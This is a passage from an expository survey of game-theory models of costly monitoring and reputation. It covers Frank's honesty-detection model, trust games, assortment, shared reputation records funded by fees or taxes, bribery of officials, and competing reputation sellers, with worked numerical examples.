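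Segments can be long enough to make the cost of watching per round as small as necessary. In their example, two partners each get 1 if both work, and one who shirks while the other works gets 2. To keep each partner's average within 0.1 of full cooperation, a segment must have more than 10(C + 12) rounds, where C is the cost of one observation. That is more than 130 rounds if an observation costs as much as a round of cooperation is worth, and more than 220 if it costs ten times as much. The players also have to value the future enough for the punishment to deter them. Under these conditions, the cost of a single observation has no upper limit, whereas accidental mistakes impose ceilings on it.

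Miyagawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion without letting players talk. In cooperative rounds, players deviate slightly with a small probability, and a public random signal occasionally tells everyone to watch. Sometimes an examination follows, in which a randomly chosen player has to show, by its choice of action, what a particular player did in the previous round. A player who did not watch may not know the answer. Because nobody watches the examinee's answer, another player acts as referee and judges it from a free but unreliable signal, such as a firm's own sales. The referee reports the verdict through its own action, and the examinee does slightly better or worse in later rounds depending on that verdict.

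This construction is necessary because simply mixing some defection into cooperation does not work in a game with two actions. A player who is willing to defect at every stage can defect forever without losing anything, whatever the partner does, so the player has no use for information about the partner and won't pay for it.

Hino (2020), in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*, avoids this by having players always help while relations are good but watch only some of the time. A player who has not watched defects in the next round, so players can't be sure that their partners are still cooperating, and this gives them a reason to watch. The result holds for small enough observation costs, and the proof requires that the gain from defecting against a cooperator exceed the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the donation game both equal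 c, so the proof does not cover it.

### Why an equilibrium may never be reached

These proofs show that nobody gains by changing strategy if everyone else follows the equilibrium, but not how people who copy successful neighbours would reach it.

For example, Brandt and Sigmund note that the mixed point with costly Tit for Tat is an equilibrium in the economists' sense, but villages that start near it move away through imitation.

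The economists' equilibria may be even harder to reach by imitation. Players who vary their behaviour must be indifferent between the alternatives, or they would always choose the better one. So imitation does not keep the frequencies at the right values, and they may drift. The strategies are also useful only when others follow them. In a population that never watches and always defects, someone who pays to watch and then announces the result loses money, because no one reacts.

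Accidental mistakes have the same limitation. Under simple standing with 5% mistakes and k = 0.02, a village of checkers is evolutionarily stable, and checkers beat cooperators in every mixture. But if the village starts with 98% cooperators, 1% checkers and 1% defectors, the checkers' advantage over cooperators is at first only a few hundredths per round, while the defectors' is more than 0.9. By the time defectors are as common as cooperators, after about five units of time, checkers still make up only about 1% of the village, far short of the 36% they need. Berger and Grüne make the same point about their own result, noting that knowing a strategy is an ESS gives no information about the size of its basin of attraction when people learn.

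## Can lasting differences among partners, or non-random meeting, keep checkers in the population?

Checkers in the basic model eliminate the bad records that make checking worthwhile, and mistakes create only enough new ones to justify low-cost checks. In real villages, bad records also arise because some people are less reliable than others throughout their lives.

In the simplest case, suppose that a tenth of the villagers always refuse to help and never copy anyone, while everyone else plays with a fixed partner as before (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9, k = 0.05). This tenth alone exceeds the 5.6% of defectors that checkers need to out-earn cooperators. Checkers therefore gain at least 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.04 per round on cooperators in every mixture, and cooperators die out among the people who do copy. When all of those people check, anyone who tries defecting earns about 1.47 less per round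 than a checker, so paid checking is strictly stable without any mistakes or fines.

But the stubborn defectors in that village earn only 0.27 per round, while checkers earn 1.74, so something has to keep supplying new defectors. A better explanation would let dishonest people earn enough to persist without that supply.

### Frank's model of scrutiny

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that being known to blush when lying is a great advantage wherever people have to trust each other. He built a model on this idea and developed it in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. As Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, describes the model, honest people never cheat a partner in a joint venture, even when nobody could punish them, and dishonest people always do. Each pair meets once.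 Posture, breathing, perspiration and facial expression differ on average between the two types, and honest people can pay to read these signs before they choose a partner.

In an example from *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the instructor's manual for Frank's microeconomics textbook, two honest partners earn 6 each and two dishonest ones earn 4 each. When a dishonest person is paired with an honest one, the dishonest person gets 8 and the honest one gets 0. An honest person can pay 1 for goggles that show who is honest.

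Let h be the share of honest people. An honest person without goggles meets partners at random and earns 6h on average. Honest people with goggles pair up with each other and each earn 6 − 1 = 5. The goggles are therefore worth buying when 6h < 5, that is, when less than five sixths of the population is honest.

When the honest share of the population, h, is below five sixths, honest people wear goggles and earn 5, while dishonest people are left with one another and earn 4, so honesty spreads. Above five sixths, honest people stop buying goggles and earn between 5 and 6. Dishonest people can now find victims, and their average payoff jumps from 4 to 8h + 4(1 − h), which is more than 7.3, so honesty declines. The population returns to five sixths honest and one sixth dishonest from either side.

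By the same reasoning, if goggles cost k, the honest share settles at 1 − k/6, so more expensive goggles mean more dishonest people. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, by Living Economics, draws the same conclusion from Frank's work. At a price of 2, however, honest people with goggles earn 4, the same as dishonest people earn among themselves. Above that price, honesty dies out. In the manual, honesty also dies out when goggles still cost 1 but the earnings of two dishonest partners rise from 4 to 5.5.

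Putting Frank's model into the terms of the donation game shows how much it changes the value of a check. Two honest partners earn b − c each, and an honest person who meets partners at random earns bh − c. Goggles are worth buying when b − c − k is larger than bh − c, or when the share of dishonest people is greater than

k/b.

In the basic model, checking was worthwhile once the share of defectors exceeded k/(cw). A checker who discovers a defector in that model saves only the cost of helping, c, because the partner stays the same. In Frank's model, honest people leave a cheat and find a better partner, so a successful check gains them b. With b = 3 and k = 0.05, checking is worthwhile once 1.7% of the population is dishonest, compared with 5.6% for Tit for Tat. Checking also remains viable at any cost k below b − c, which here is twice the cost of helping.

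Frank's population does not swing out of control because honest people adjust their scrutiny immediately. They put on goggles when the dishonest share rises above a sixth and take them off when it falls below. They don't have to inherit the habit or copy it from a neighbour. In the basic model, by contrast, checkers had to multiply from a small remnant.

The break-even point also assumes that an honest person without goggles meets others at random. But goggles show who is honest, and people wearing them would be happy to pair with an honest person who has none. If the wearers seek that person out, the person earns 6 without paying, and nobody has much reason to buy. If the wearers pair off among themselves first and leave that person with the dishonest, the person earns 0, and buying makes sense even when far more than five sixths of the population are honest. This problem is hard to see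 in the manual because it treats honest people as a group that always decides alike.

### What if the dishonest learn to blush?

In Frank's model, honest people have one marker and dishonest people another. The main objection is that the model leaves out dishonest people who have the honest marker. Koliofotis traces this objection to the biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West, who see in the model a "green beard", a visible trait tied to a tendency to help others who have it. If a mutation separates the trait from the tendency, its carriers keep the trait but stop helping. They still receive help from everyone who trusts the trait, so they spread.

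In the manual's example, if all dishonest people could pass as honest, goggles would not help anyone tell the two groups apart. Honest people would earn 6h without goggles and 6h − 1 with them, and dishonest people would earn more at every value of h.

Koliofotis defends Frank by focusing on the emotion that causes the behaviour. If sympathy produces both the help and the facial expression, a mutation that removes the help by weakening sympathy also changes the expression. A dishonest person would then look different, at least on average, and would have to pair with other dishonest people. Koliofotis calls this a "red beard" and classifies the expression as an index, a signal that cannot be faked because the quality it shows also produces it.

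This rescues the model only if the link is hard to break. Actors can cry on demand, and a brain with separate mechanisms for sympathy and its facial expression could lose the sympathy and keep the expression. Koliofotis replies that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms instead of building separate ones, so the two probably share parts. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how brains are built, which analyzing payoffs cannot settle. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the alternative, an arms race. Frank expected investment in scrutiny to rise with the losses that cheats cause, and investment in deception should rise with the gains from cheating. The result may be a standoff, or one side may pull ahead.

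Laboratory evidence does not clearly support Frank. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, report that people predict their partners' choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, but that selfish players still earn more than those who cooperate conditionally. Frank (2005) argues in his reply in the same journal issue, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, that economists should add a taste such as honesty to their models only if it plausibly does not hamper people who compete for resources. Reading faces a little better than chance may not be enough for such a taste to meet that standard.

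### Trust and the people who keep it

A record of past behaviour predicts future behaviour only if people differ. Suppose every villager has a 70% chance of keeping any given promise. Someone who has just broken three in a row is still as likely as anyone else to keep the next one, so paying to look up the record is a waste of money. If some villagers keep nearly all their promises and others hardly any, the record becomes worth paying for.

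In *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2009), McNamara, Stephens, Dall and Houston proposed an explanation for why animals and people have lasting differences in character. They found that when individuals can monitor each other's cooperative tendencies at a cost, selection can favour inherited differences in trustworthiness, which in turn make monitoring worthwhile for some individuals.

An illustration with invented payoffs shows how the two can support each other. A truster decides whether to rely on a trustee. If the truster refuses, both earn 1. If the truster relies on a trustworthy person, both earn 3, and if the person turns out to be untrustworthy, the truster gets 0 and the trustee 5. For k = 0.2, the truster can find out in advance which kind of person the trustee is. If t is the share of trustworthy people, the truster's average payoffs are

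trust everyone: 3t
refuse everyone: 1
check, then trust only the trustworthy: 3t + (1 − t) − 0.2.

Checking is the best choice when between 10% and 80% of trustees are trustworthy. Below 10%, it is better to refuse everyone, and above 80%, it is better to trust everyone.

If a share m of trusters check and the rest trust everyone, an untrustworthy trustee earns 5(1 − m) + m, or 5 − 4m. A trustworthy one always earns 3, so the two earn the same when half the trusters check. There is therefore an equilibrium in which 80% of trustees are trustworthy and half the trusters check. Both kinds of trustee then earn 3, and trusters earn 2.4 whether they check or not.

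This looks like Frank's mixture, but the population settles there only if trusters adjust their behavior in certain ways. If they always choose the better option under current conditions, as Frank's honest people do, they all check when fewer than 80% of partners are trustworthy and none check when more are. The trustworthy share then moves to 80% and stays there. If trusters instead copy each other, the number of checkers rises as long as checkers do better, so far more than half are checking by the time the trustworthy share reaches 80%. That share then rises past 80%, checkers decline for a long time, and then the trustworthy share falls.

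Under the replicator equation, with people copying trusters and trustees separately, the two shares circle around the balance for ever. They come no closer to it and move no further away. Making trusters copy each other ten times as often does not change this. (If a circle is so wide that the trustworthy share falls below a third, refusing everyone begins to beat trusting everyone, and trust may collapse.)

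In 2000 Güth, Kliemt and Peleg had found the same division in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*. Their players choose rationally, but the preferences that determine whether they honor trust evolve according to material success. For some payoffs there is a single equilibrium in which all types are present. If people inherit whether they are informed, the population cycles around this equilibrium without converging. Earlier studies, in which people decided for themselves whether to buy information, had found convergence.

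Both trust models do better than the basic model, where the swings grew until defectors took over. This is possible because checking and trustworthiness are separate habits in the trust game. In the donation game, a checker is also a helper, so the spread of checkers directly raises the earnings of everyone who receives help, which amplifies the swings. In the trust game, a truster's habit of checking has no effect on other trusters. Still, the cycles in the trust models give no more protection against chance than those of Tit for Tat players who make mistakes.

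Permanent types can also undermine cooperation. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2016) study strangers who play a Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing a few of the partner's past actions. They find that adding a small fraction of people committed to a fixed way of playing destabilises every mechanism for cooperation that earlier work had proposed for this setting, though one new combination of strategies survives. So the stubborn tenth in the first example, who sustain checking in a game between fixed partners, might destabilise cooperation in a different setting.

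### Meeting and watching your own kind

Every calculation so far except Frank's assumes that people meet at random. But families stay close together, and some people avoid neighbours who have let them down. Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation*, ask whether such patterns can protect checkers despite the cost of checking.

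They use the donation game with changing partners and the usual three strategies. In each round two people meet and each may help the other. The game lasts R rounds. A person is more likely, by a factor A, to meet someone of the same type than someone of either other type, so a checker's partner is another checker with probability

Az / (x + y + Az).

When A is 1, people meet at random. When A is above 1, they tend to meet their own type (positive assortment), and when it is below 1, they tend to meet other types (negative assortment). A second factor, which works the same way, determines whether checkers watch other checkers more or less often than they watch everybody else. Brush and colleagues believe nobody had studied this kind of assortment before.

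After each round, a checker observes only a fraction of the population and judges people by image scoring. A known person stays known from one round to the next with a certain probability, and otherwise becomes a stranger again. Checkers help the good, refuse the bad, and help strangers half the time. At the end of the R rounds, each checker incurs a single cost S for gathering and storing information, or k = S/R per round.

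The next table gives their results for free information, with b = 10, c = 1 and ten rounds. Checkers observe 85% of the population per round and remember each person with probability 0.95. Universal defection is also stable in every row, so the outcome depends on the population's initial mix of strategies.

| Factor for meeting own type | Factor for checkers watching checkers | Best lasting outcome |
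|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Endless cycles of all three types |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | A stable mixture of all three types |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | A stable mixture of cooperators and checkers |
| 1.005 | 1.17 | A stable mixture of cooperators and checkers |
| 1.24 | 1.17 | A stable mixture of cooperators and defectors |

When players are slightly more likely than chance to meet other types, the fragile cycles that Nowak and Sigmund found become a stable mixture, and a somewhat stronger tendency eliminates the defectors.

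The last row is the familiar case in which cooperators protect themselves by keeping to their own company, without any checkers. A short calculation shows how strong this preference must be. The advantage of meeting cooperators more often is greatest when cooperators and defectors are equally common. A cooperator then has a cooperative partner with probability A/(A + 1) and a defector has one with probability 1/(A + 1), so cooperators do better if b(A − 1)/(A + 1) is larger than c, or

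A > (b + c)/(b − c).

With b = 10 and c = 1, cooperators persist only if people are more than 1.22 times as likely to meet their own type as another. If they are 1.24 times as likely, the population settles at about 63% cooperators, provided it starts above 37%. With b = 3 and c = 1, people would have to be more than twice as likely to meet their own type.

Negative assortment, in which people tend to meet other types, normally hurts cooperation because cooperators meet defectors more often. Checkers reverse this effect. Without defectors, checkers and cooperators settle at a balance, much as they do when players make mistakes, because checkers sometimes refuse to help each other but also give less help away. Negative assortment leads checkers to meet more cooperators, who always help them, so checkers earn more and their share at the balance rises until it is high enough to make defection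 unprofitable.

Positive assortment in observation has a similar effect through a different mechanism. Checkers who watch each other know more about each other. Since they always help people they know to be good but help strangers only half the time, more of their help goes to fellow checkers and less to cooperators.

Either pattern could arise unintentionally. Brush and colleagues suggest that offspring who move away from their parents will tend to meet other types, while animals that inherit their parents' social contacts will tend to meet their own. The two factors can also differ. Birds in a dense forest may exchange calls when they are too far apart to see each other, so they would interact widely but observe only their neighbours.

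### How better information lets defectors in

Surprisingly, if checkers in the model observe few people and remember them poorly, improving either skill protects cooperation at first but then weakens it. Brush and colleagues show this for checkers who observe 30% of the population, with both factors at 0.93. The shares in the next table are new calculations from their payoff formulas.

| Chance of remembering a person | Checkers needed to keep out a few defectors | Checkers at the balance with cooperators | Best lasting outcome |
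|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | More than 100% | – | Defectors only |
| 0.6 | 41% | 51% | Cooperators and checkers |
| 1 | 15% | 14% | All three types |

When memory is poor, checkers recognise so few defectors that no number of checkers could keep defectors out. Better memory lowers the share of checkers needed, but it also lowers the share that the population sustains. Checkers always help the cooperators they recognise, so a population with well-informed checkers can hold more cooperators who do not check. At a memory of 0.6, the share of checkers is ten percentage points above what is needed, but at perfect memory it falls just short, and defectors enter and stay.

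If checkers with perfect memories see nearly everyone, defectors get so little help that they disappear again. The danger is greatest with a moderate amount of information, which is enough to help the cooperators but not to stop the defectors they attract.

This happens only if checkers sometimes refuse strangers. When they always help strangers, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model, checkers and cooperators again do equally well, and more information does no harm. Real checkers might not stay suspicious, since trusting checkers replaced suspicious ones in Nowak and Sigmund's game. Brush and colleagues fix the chance of helping a stranger at one half. They show that the stable mixture of cooperators and checkers exists for any chance below 1, but they don't let that chance evolve.

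### The price that assortment can bear

Costly information, like a good memory, lowers the checkers' share at the balance with cooperators. In Brush and colleagues' example, checkers observe 80% of the population and remember each person with probability 0.9, with b = 10, c = 1 and ten rounds as before. At a total cost of 0.005, cooperators and checkers keep defectors out. At 0.035, there are too few checkers to do this, and all three types coexist. At 0.065, checkers do so badly that defectors take over from any starting point.

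These costs are tiny. Helping costs 1 per round and is worth 10 to the recipient, while a check that costs 0.065 in total over ten rounds costs 0.0065 per round. By comparison, checkers under simple standing could bear up to 0.045 per round when 5% of help failed.

The exact figures are uncertain because the caption to this example probably contains a misprint. It gives both assortment factors as 1.01, but the paper's main diagram shows that equal factors stabilise cooperation only when both are below 1. If both are 0.93, as in the example about memory, the payoff formulas give a somewhat higher limit on the cost of checking. Checkers then make up about 14% of the population when information is free, and 13% are needed to keep out defectors. A total cost of about 0.11, or 0.011 per round, eliminates this margin of one percentage point. Assortment of this strength can therefore sustain a little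 checking, but not an hour spent asking around.

Costs also change the effect of observing more people. When information is free, observing more of the population eventually drives defectors out of a mixture of all three types, but when it is expensive enough, observing more breaks up the mixture and leaves only defectors. The harm comes from the cooperators, who gain from being better known without paying anything. It does not come from higher costs, because checkers in this model pay the same amount however much they observe.

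Brush and colleagues note that Suzuki and Kimura reached a similar conclusion in 2013, finding that information costs make it harder for indirect reciprocity to support cooperation. Brush and colleagues also predict that if checkers' skills could evolve, observation and memory might decline over the generations until checkers know too little to protect anyone, because less informed checkers are more common at the balance with cooperators. They think this may apply only to image scoring and leave other assessment rules to future work.

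## Who pays when everyone can read the same reputations?

A villager who spends an hour asking around learns something the other villagers don't. Suppose the village instead keeps a book in the square, in which witnesses write down who helped and who refused. Watching and writing take time, but reading takes almost none.

When each checker pays for private information, a player can save the cost k only by giving up that information, as unconditional cooperators and defectors do. With a shared book of reputations, an evader can leave the writing to others and still refuse to help defectors. Under simple standing with 5% mistakes, checkers can resist unconditional cooperators as long as k is below 0.045, because cooperators waste some help on people with a bad record. Evaders avoid that waste without paying k, so checkers can't resist them at any positive k.

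### Why recording doesn't pay the person who records

*Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) showed that this problem does not depend on how the village judges people. In their model, players meet new partners every round, and one witness to each act decides whether to pay k to record it. A player's strategy has two independent parts, a rule for helping and a probability of recording.

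Let G be the chance that a player is in good standing now, r the share of acts that witnesses record, and J the chance that the assessment rule would count the player's latest act as good. The player's chance of being in good standing in the next round is

rJ + (1 − r)G.

If the witness records the act, the player gets a new reputation, and otherwise the old one stays. J depends on the player's own helping and reputation and on the partners' reputations, but not on whether the player records what others do. The player's recording doesn't affect r either, because one person's habits don't change the average in a very large population. Everyone starts with a good reputation, so two players who help in the same way have the same chance of good standing in the second round, and therefore in every later round.

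Both players then give and receive the same help, so their payoffs differ only because one of them pays k whenever it records. Never recording therefore earns the most, whatever a player's rule for helping. Suzuki and Kimura's proof covers every assessment rule that uses the donor's act and both players' reputations. It also covers players who consider their own reputation when deciding whether to help.

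Evaders refuse to help defectors, just as recorders do, so their payoff is exactly k higher than recorders' whether defectors are rare or common. An invasion of defectors therefore cannot help recorders overtake evaders, although it could help checkers overtake rivals who helped blindly.

How long the village would last can be calculated for the running example (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and k = 0.05). Suppose that everyone helps people in good standing, a share r of the villagers record what they witness, and nobody makes mistakes. A lone defector receives help until a witness first records a refusal, so it earns an average of

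b(1 − w) / (1 − w + wr)

per round. The others earn b − c, apart from the cost of recording. The defector does worse than an evader when

r > (1 − w)c / (w(b − c)),

or 5.6%. This is the same formula as the share of Tit for Tat players needed to beat defectors when checking is free, although here r is the share of people who write in the book.

If 1% of the villagers are evaders at first, the share of recorders falls below 5.6% after about 150 units of time. Average earnings rise from 1.95 to almost 2 during this time because the villagers spend less on keeping records. By then, a defector keeps a good reputation for about 18 rounds instead of one, and defection becomes profitable.

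In a small village, a recorder might benefit from its own warning. But in a village of 200, a known defector has only a 1 in 199 chance of being the recorder's next partner. With an average of nine further rounds, the record saves the recorder at most 0.045, even when the witness is certain to have seen a defector.

### What happened in the simulations?

Suzuki and Kimura also simulated 200 players with scores from −5 to +5 and cut-offs for helping, as Nowak and Sigmund had done. Each round had a donor, a recipient and a witness, all chosen at random. Each player took part in an average of 3, 5 or 7 rounds per generation. Intended help failed 5% of the time, and one offspring in a hundred changed its cut-off or its recording habit at random. They measured cooperation under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging in the thousandth generation and averaged it over 200 runs.

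When recording was free, cooperation was more common in longer games and when helping cost less. When recording cost 10% of the benefit of help, cooperation disappeared under all three rules. It also disappeared when recording cost 1%, and the two sets of results overlap on the graph. Having recipients do the recording instead of witnesses made no difference.

An obvious remedy is to lower the reputation of people who don't record. Suzuki and Kimura added a fourth player to each round, who watched the witness and could pay to raise the witness's score for recording or lower it for not recording. This failed as well, unless watching the witness was free. Nobody watched the fourth player, so those who skipped watching earned more, and once they had taken over, witnesses had no reason to record. Adding a fifth player to watch the fourth would only create the same problem with the fifth.

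These results apply to populations in which everyone meets and copies everyone else. Suzuki and Kimura suggest that recorders might survive if they lived together in groups that outcompeted other groups, or if they formed clusters on a social network. They did not test either idea.

### Refusing help to people who don't pay

The chain of people monitoring other monitors ends if the shared reputation record also shows who has paid for it. Sasaki and colleagues split each round into two stages. In the first, everyone can pay k into a central account, which they compare to an automatic utility payment. In the second, players meet and decide whether to help. Checkers help only people who have a good record and have paid. The assessment rule treats non-payers like people with bad records, so refusing to help them doesn't harm a checker's own reputation.

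When everyone pays, a share g = 1/(1 + e) has a good record, as before, with e again the chance that help fails. Each payer receives b(1 − e)g, gives away c(1 − e)g and pays k. A defector receives nothing at all. Paying is therefore stable if

k < (b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e).

The next table gives the highest k at which a village of paying checkers resists each newcomer, under simple standing with 5% mistakes. The figures are new calculations from the payoffs given by Sasaki and colleagues.

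| Newcomer who does not pay | Everyone can get help | Only payers can get help |
|---|---|---|
| Evader | None | 2.71 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.045 | 2.76 |
| Defector | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Unconditional cooperators, the most dangerous newcomers when checking was private, are now the least dangerous because those who haven't paid get no help but still help everyone. Evaders do a little worse than defectors because they still help payers. The fee can take up nine tenths of the 2 that each villager gains from cooperation, because a villager who doesn't pay loses the whole gain.

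Paying also gets started more easily. In a village of only payers and defectors, with k = 0.05, payers do better than defectors once their share exceeds 2.6%, compared with about 38% under simple standing without the payment rule. A defector can still regain a good name by refusing to help a bad recipient, but gains nothing from that name until it pays.

Sasaki and colleagues illustrate a harder case, with b = 1.5, c = 1, k = 0.3 and 1% mistakes. Paying checkers win from about 61.5% of all possible starting mixtures of the four strategies and die out otherwise. Evaders contribute to these wins because they read the book and so help anyone who pays. In a village of only defectors and evaders, the first payer earns more than anyone else if more than about 20% are evaders.

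That calculation assumes the book is complete even when only one person pays for it, but real records have fixed costs. Suppose the book costs 0.05 per villager to keep, and those who pay split the whole bill. If only a tenth pay, each pays 0.5. With the bill split this way, payers in the running example need to make up about 16% of the village to beat defectors, compared with 2.6% under a fixed fee.

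The account may also be wrong about who has paid. Sasaki and colleagues work out the conditions for the case where it records payers as non-payers, and non-payers as payers, with the same probability. The table applies their formulas to b = 3, c = 1 and help that fails 5% of the time.

| Wrong entries about payment | Highest k against defectors | Highest k against evaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.81 | 2.71 |
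| 5% | 1.71 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Up to an error rate of about 35%, defectors limit the fee. Above that, evaders limit it, because an evader behaves well and needs only one mistake, about payment, to get help. At 50%, the entries contain no information, so no one has a reason to pay.

### What if payers are too kind to non-payers?

Prepayment allows one more kind of free-rider. Some villagers might pay the fee and refuse people with a bad record, but help anyone who has behaved well, whether or not that person has paid. Sasaki and colleagues call them non-linking discriminators, but they are called "lenient payers" here. When everyone pays, lenient and strict payers earn the same, so lenient payers can spread by neutral drift, as unconditional cooperators did among checkers when checking was free.

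Sasaki and colleagues left the problem for later work, but a short calculation suggests that it is less serious than the earlier drift. Ignore mistakes, and consider the worst kind of evader, who pays nothing and helps other evaders too. It receives help from everyone except the strict payers. If l is the share of strict payers, the evader loses bl and saves k, so evaders can spread among lenient payers only when

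l < k/b.

With b = 3 and k = 0.05, defectors can invade only if strict payers drift below 1.7% of the village, whereas with free Tit for Tat they could begin to invade at 37%.

Even then the evaders defeat themselves. A strict payer saves c whenever it refuses an evader, while a lenient payer helps. If v is the share of evaders, strict payers grow at the per-head rate

v[c(1 − l) + bl − k],

which is positive for as long as there are any evaders and k is less than c. With Tit for Tat, a similar expression was negative when checkers were rare, because a checker lost c to each defector in the opening round. Here the account shows who has paid before anyone gives help, so a strict payer loses nothing in the opening round. If drift had left only one strict payer in a thousand, evaders would peak at about 9% of the village and then decline.

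The danger is that the last strict payer disappears, which can happen in a small village. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results in which mistakes at the payment stage make strict payers better off than lenient ones. Strict payers probably benefit for the same reason that mistakes favoured checkers over cooperators: the account always lists a few people as non-payers, and refusing them saves the cost of helping.

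### Who audits the tax, and who audits the auditors?

The central account of Sasaki and colleagues has no staff. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Kessinger and Plotkin add people who might dodge the fee unnoticed and officials who might take bribes. Their institution comes from *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021). Each member judges one randomly chosen act by every villager. If enough members approve of a villager, the institution announces to everyone that the villager is good.

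The institution has no other power. Kessinger and Plotkin compare it to the medieval Church, which could excommunicate a king but relied on the faithful to act on the verdict. Refusing to help a bad person saves the cost of helping, so the villagers lose nothing by punishing.

Under stern judging with only private opinions, defectors take over and everyone earns nothing. If everyone instead checks reputations with a one-member institution that misjudges an act with probability a, each villager earns (b − c)(1 − a). This is the most a villager would rationally pay in tax for the institution. With b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.05, it is 1.9 per round.

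The maximum compares a village that has an institution with one that has none. But the institution remains whether or not any single villager pays, so each villager is as tempted as before to dodge the tax. Kessinger and Plotkin therefore let the institution audit people. In each round it catches each dodger with some probability and announces that the dodger is bad. They prove that dodgers who otherwise behave like checkers cannot spread if this probability exceeds the tax divided by the maximum. For a tax of 0.05 and a maximum of 1.9, catching just over 2.6% of dodgers per round is enough.

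Comparing payoffs directly gives a slightly lower figure. A dodger who is caught loses help worth b(1 − a), or 2.85, so a 1.8% chance of being caught outweighs a saving of 0.05.

Dodgers who also refuse to help anyone are a smaller threat, since their behaviour already gives them a bad reputation. In this example they are in good standing only 9.5% of the time, and even without audits they would earn about 0.29 per round, compared with 1.85 for taxpayers. An institution that judged only how people treat each other would stop these dodgers but miss the ones who help others.

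Kessinger and Plotkin leave out unconditional cooperators. These cooperators would not be a threat at this level of tax anyway, because stern judging gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad person. With 5% misjudgements, a cooperator earns about 0.19 less than a checker before tax, so it is worse off even if it avoids the whole 0.05 tax.

The officials are the next people who might cheat. Their salaries come from the tax, so a village of N people who each pay k gives the institution Nk per round to share. If an audit catches a corrupt official with probability β, and the official then loses that round's salary, a bribe has to be worth more than β times the salary. A villager who wants a guaranteed good name has to bribe every official, at a total price of

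βNk

per round. The number of officials cancels out, because a larger staff means smaller salaries and so cheaper bribes.

A defector who pays this bribe every round earns b − βNk, and an honest taxpayer earns 1.9 − k. With b = 3 and k = 0.05, honesty earns more only if βN is more than 23. A village of 100 would have to catch a corrupt official more than 23% of the time in each round, but a town of 10,000 only more than 0.23% of the time, because its officials have more to lose. Raising the tax to 0.2 lowers the detection rate the village needs to 6.5%, because better-paid officials cost more to bribe. A higher tax therefore makes cooperation safer against bribery, although it makes ordinary tax dodging more tempting.

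More careful cheats offer a bribe only after an audit catches them, so better tax audits can make matters worse. Suppose nobody audits the officials, so a bribe costs almost nothing. If tax audits rarely catch defectors who dodge the tax, those defectors do worse than honest villagers, because they usually have a bad reputation and no occasion to bribe anyone. If audits catch more than about 58% of them per round, they bribe their way to a good reputation so often that they do better than honest villagers. According to the formulas, tougher tax audits help against these cheats only when βNk exceeds about 2.7.

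Kessinger and Plotkin assign no cost to either kind of audit, but somebody has to audit the officials. This brings back the problem of the fourth player in Suzuki and Kimura's simulations, though on a smaller scale. A village can pay one auditor to watch a few officials, whereas the simulations needed someone to watch every witness.

The maximum tax also depends on how well the villagers could cooperate without an institution. Kessinger and Plotkin consider a society divided into groups whose members already agree with each other about reputations. If those groups can sustain some cooperation on their own, they gain less from a central institution and will pay less for it, and the lower tax makes the institution easier to corrupt. They also expect inequality to weaken such institutions, since rich people have more to gain from dodging tax and more means to do so, but their model treats everyone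 as equally wealthy.

### Can competition keep a seller of reputations honest?

A private monitor, such as a credit bureau, can fund itself without taxes by showing its records only to people who pay. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two monitors that sell reputations to checkers for a fee, which corresponds to k. Unconditional cooperators and defectors buy nothing.

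Monitors earn the fee whether or not they watch anyone, so they are tempted to invent their records. Nakamura and Dieckmann let a monitor choose the probability with which it observes each encounter. The cost of observation rises from zero when it watches no one towards infinity as it approaches complete coverage. For acts it doesn't observe, the monitor can make up a reputation at no cost, in line with the average. If 90% of players are good, it calls the player good with a probability of 90%.

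The clients never check the records. They compare how well each monitor's clients are doing and vote for the monitor whose clients are doing better. The losing monitor, which expects to lose clients, then copies the winner's fee and coverage. Nakamura and Dieckmann call this voting by hands, as opposed to voting by feet, in which clients would leave.

In runs with b = 10, c = 1 and monitors that misjudge one act in ten, populations started with no monitoring and no fee. Clients reacted a thousand times as strongly to a difference between monitors as players did to a difference between strategies. When 30% of players were checkers and the rest defectors, monitoring never took hold. When half were checkers, it did, under both simple standing and stern judging. Under image scoring, monitoring died out even in a population of only checkers, because more monitoring gave bad reputations to a larger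 number of well-behaved checkers.

Success depends on players switching quickly between monitors but being slow to give up checking. If they give up checking as readily as they switch monitors, a bad monitor loses its market before it has a reason to improve. Being slow to stop checking in effect commits players to keep buying, so monitors have to adapt.

Of the two assessment rules that work, stern judging takes hold from a wider range of starting points, and a monitor that uses it beats one that uses simple standing. But the two monitors sometimes disagree about a player, and under stern judging these disagreements spread, as they do among villagers with private opinions. Customers therefore need very accurate records, monitors watch nearly everything, and players still cooperate less than under simple standing, which works with loose, cheap monitoring. No rule beats both of the others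 in every case, because simple standing always beats image scoring, and image scoring can beat stern judging when there are many defectors.

Charging for access removes evaders but not unconditional cooperators, who pay no fee. New calculations assume a single monitor that watches everything, misjudges 10% of acts, and has only checkers as customers, with b = 10 and c = 1. Under simple standing, a checker saves 0.1 per round by refusing the tenth of the population with a bad name, so unconditional cooperators do better at any fee above 0.1. Under stern judging, unconditional cooperators also lose their own good name more often, so the fee can reach 0.9 before they do better. This may partly explain why stern judging supports expensive monitoring so well in Nakamura and Dieckmann's results.

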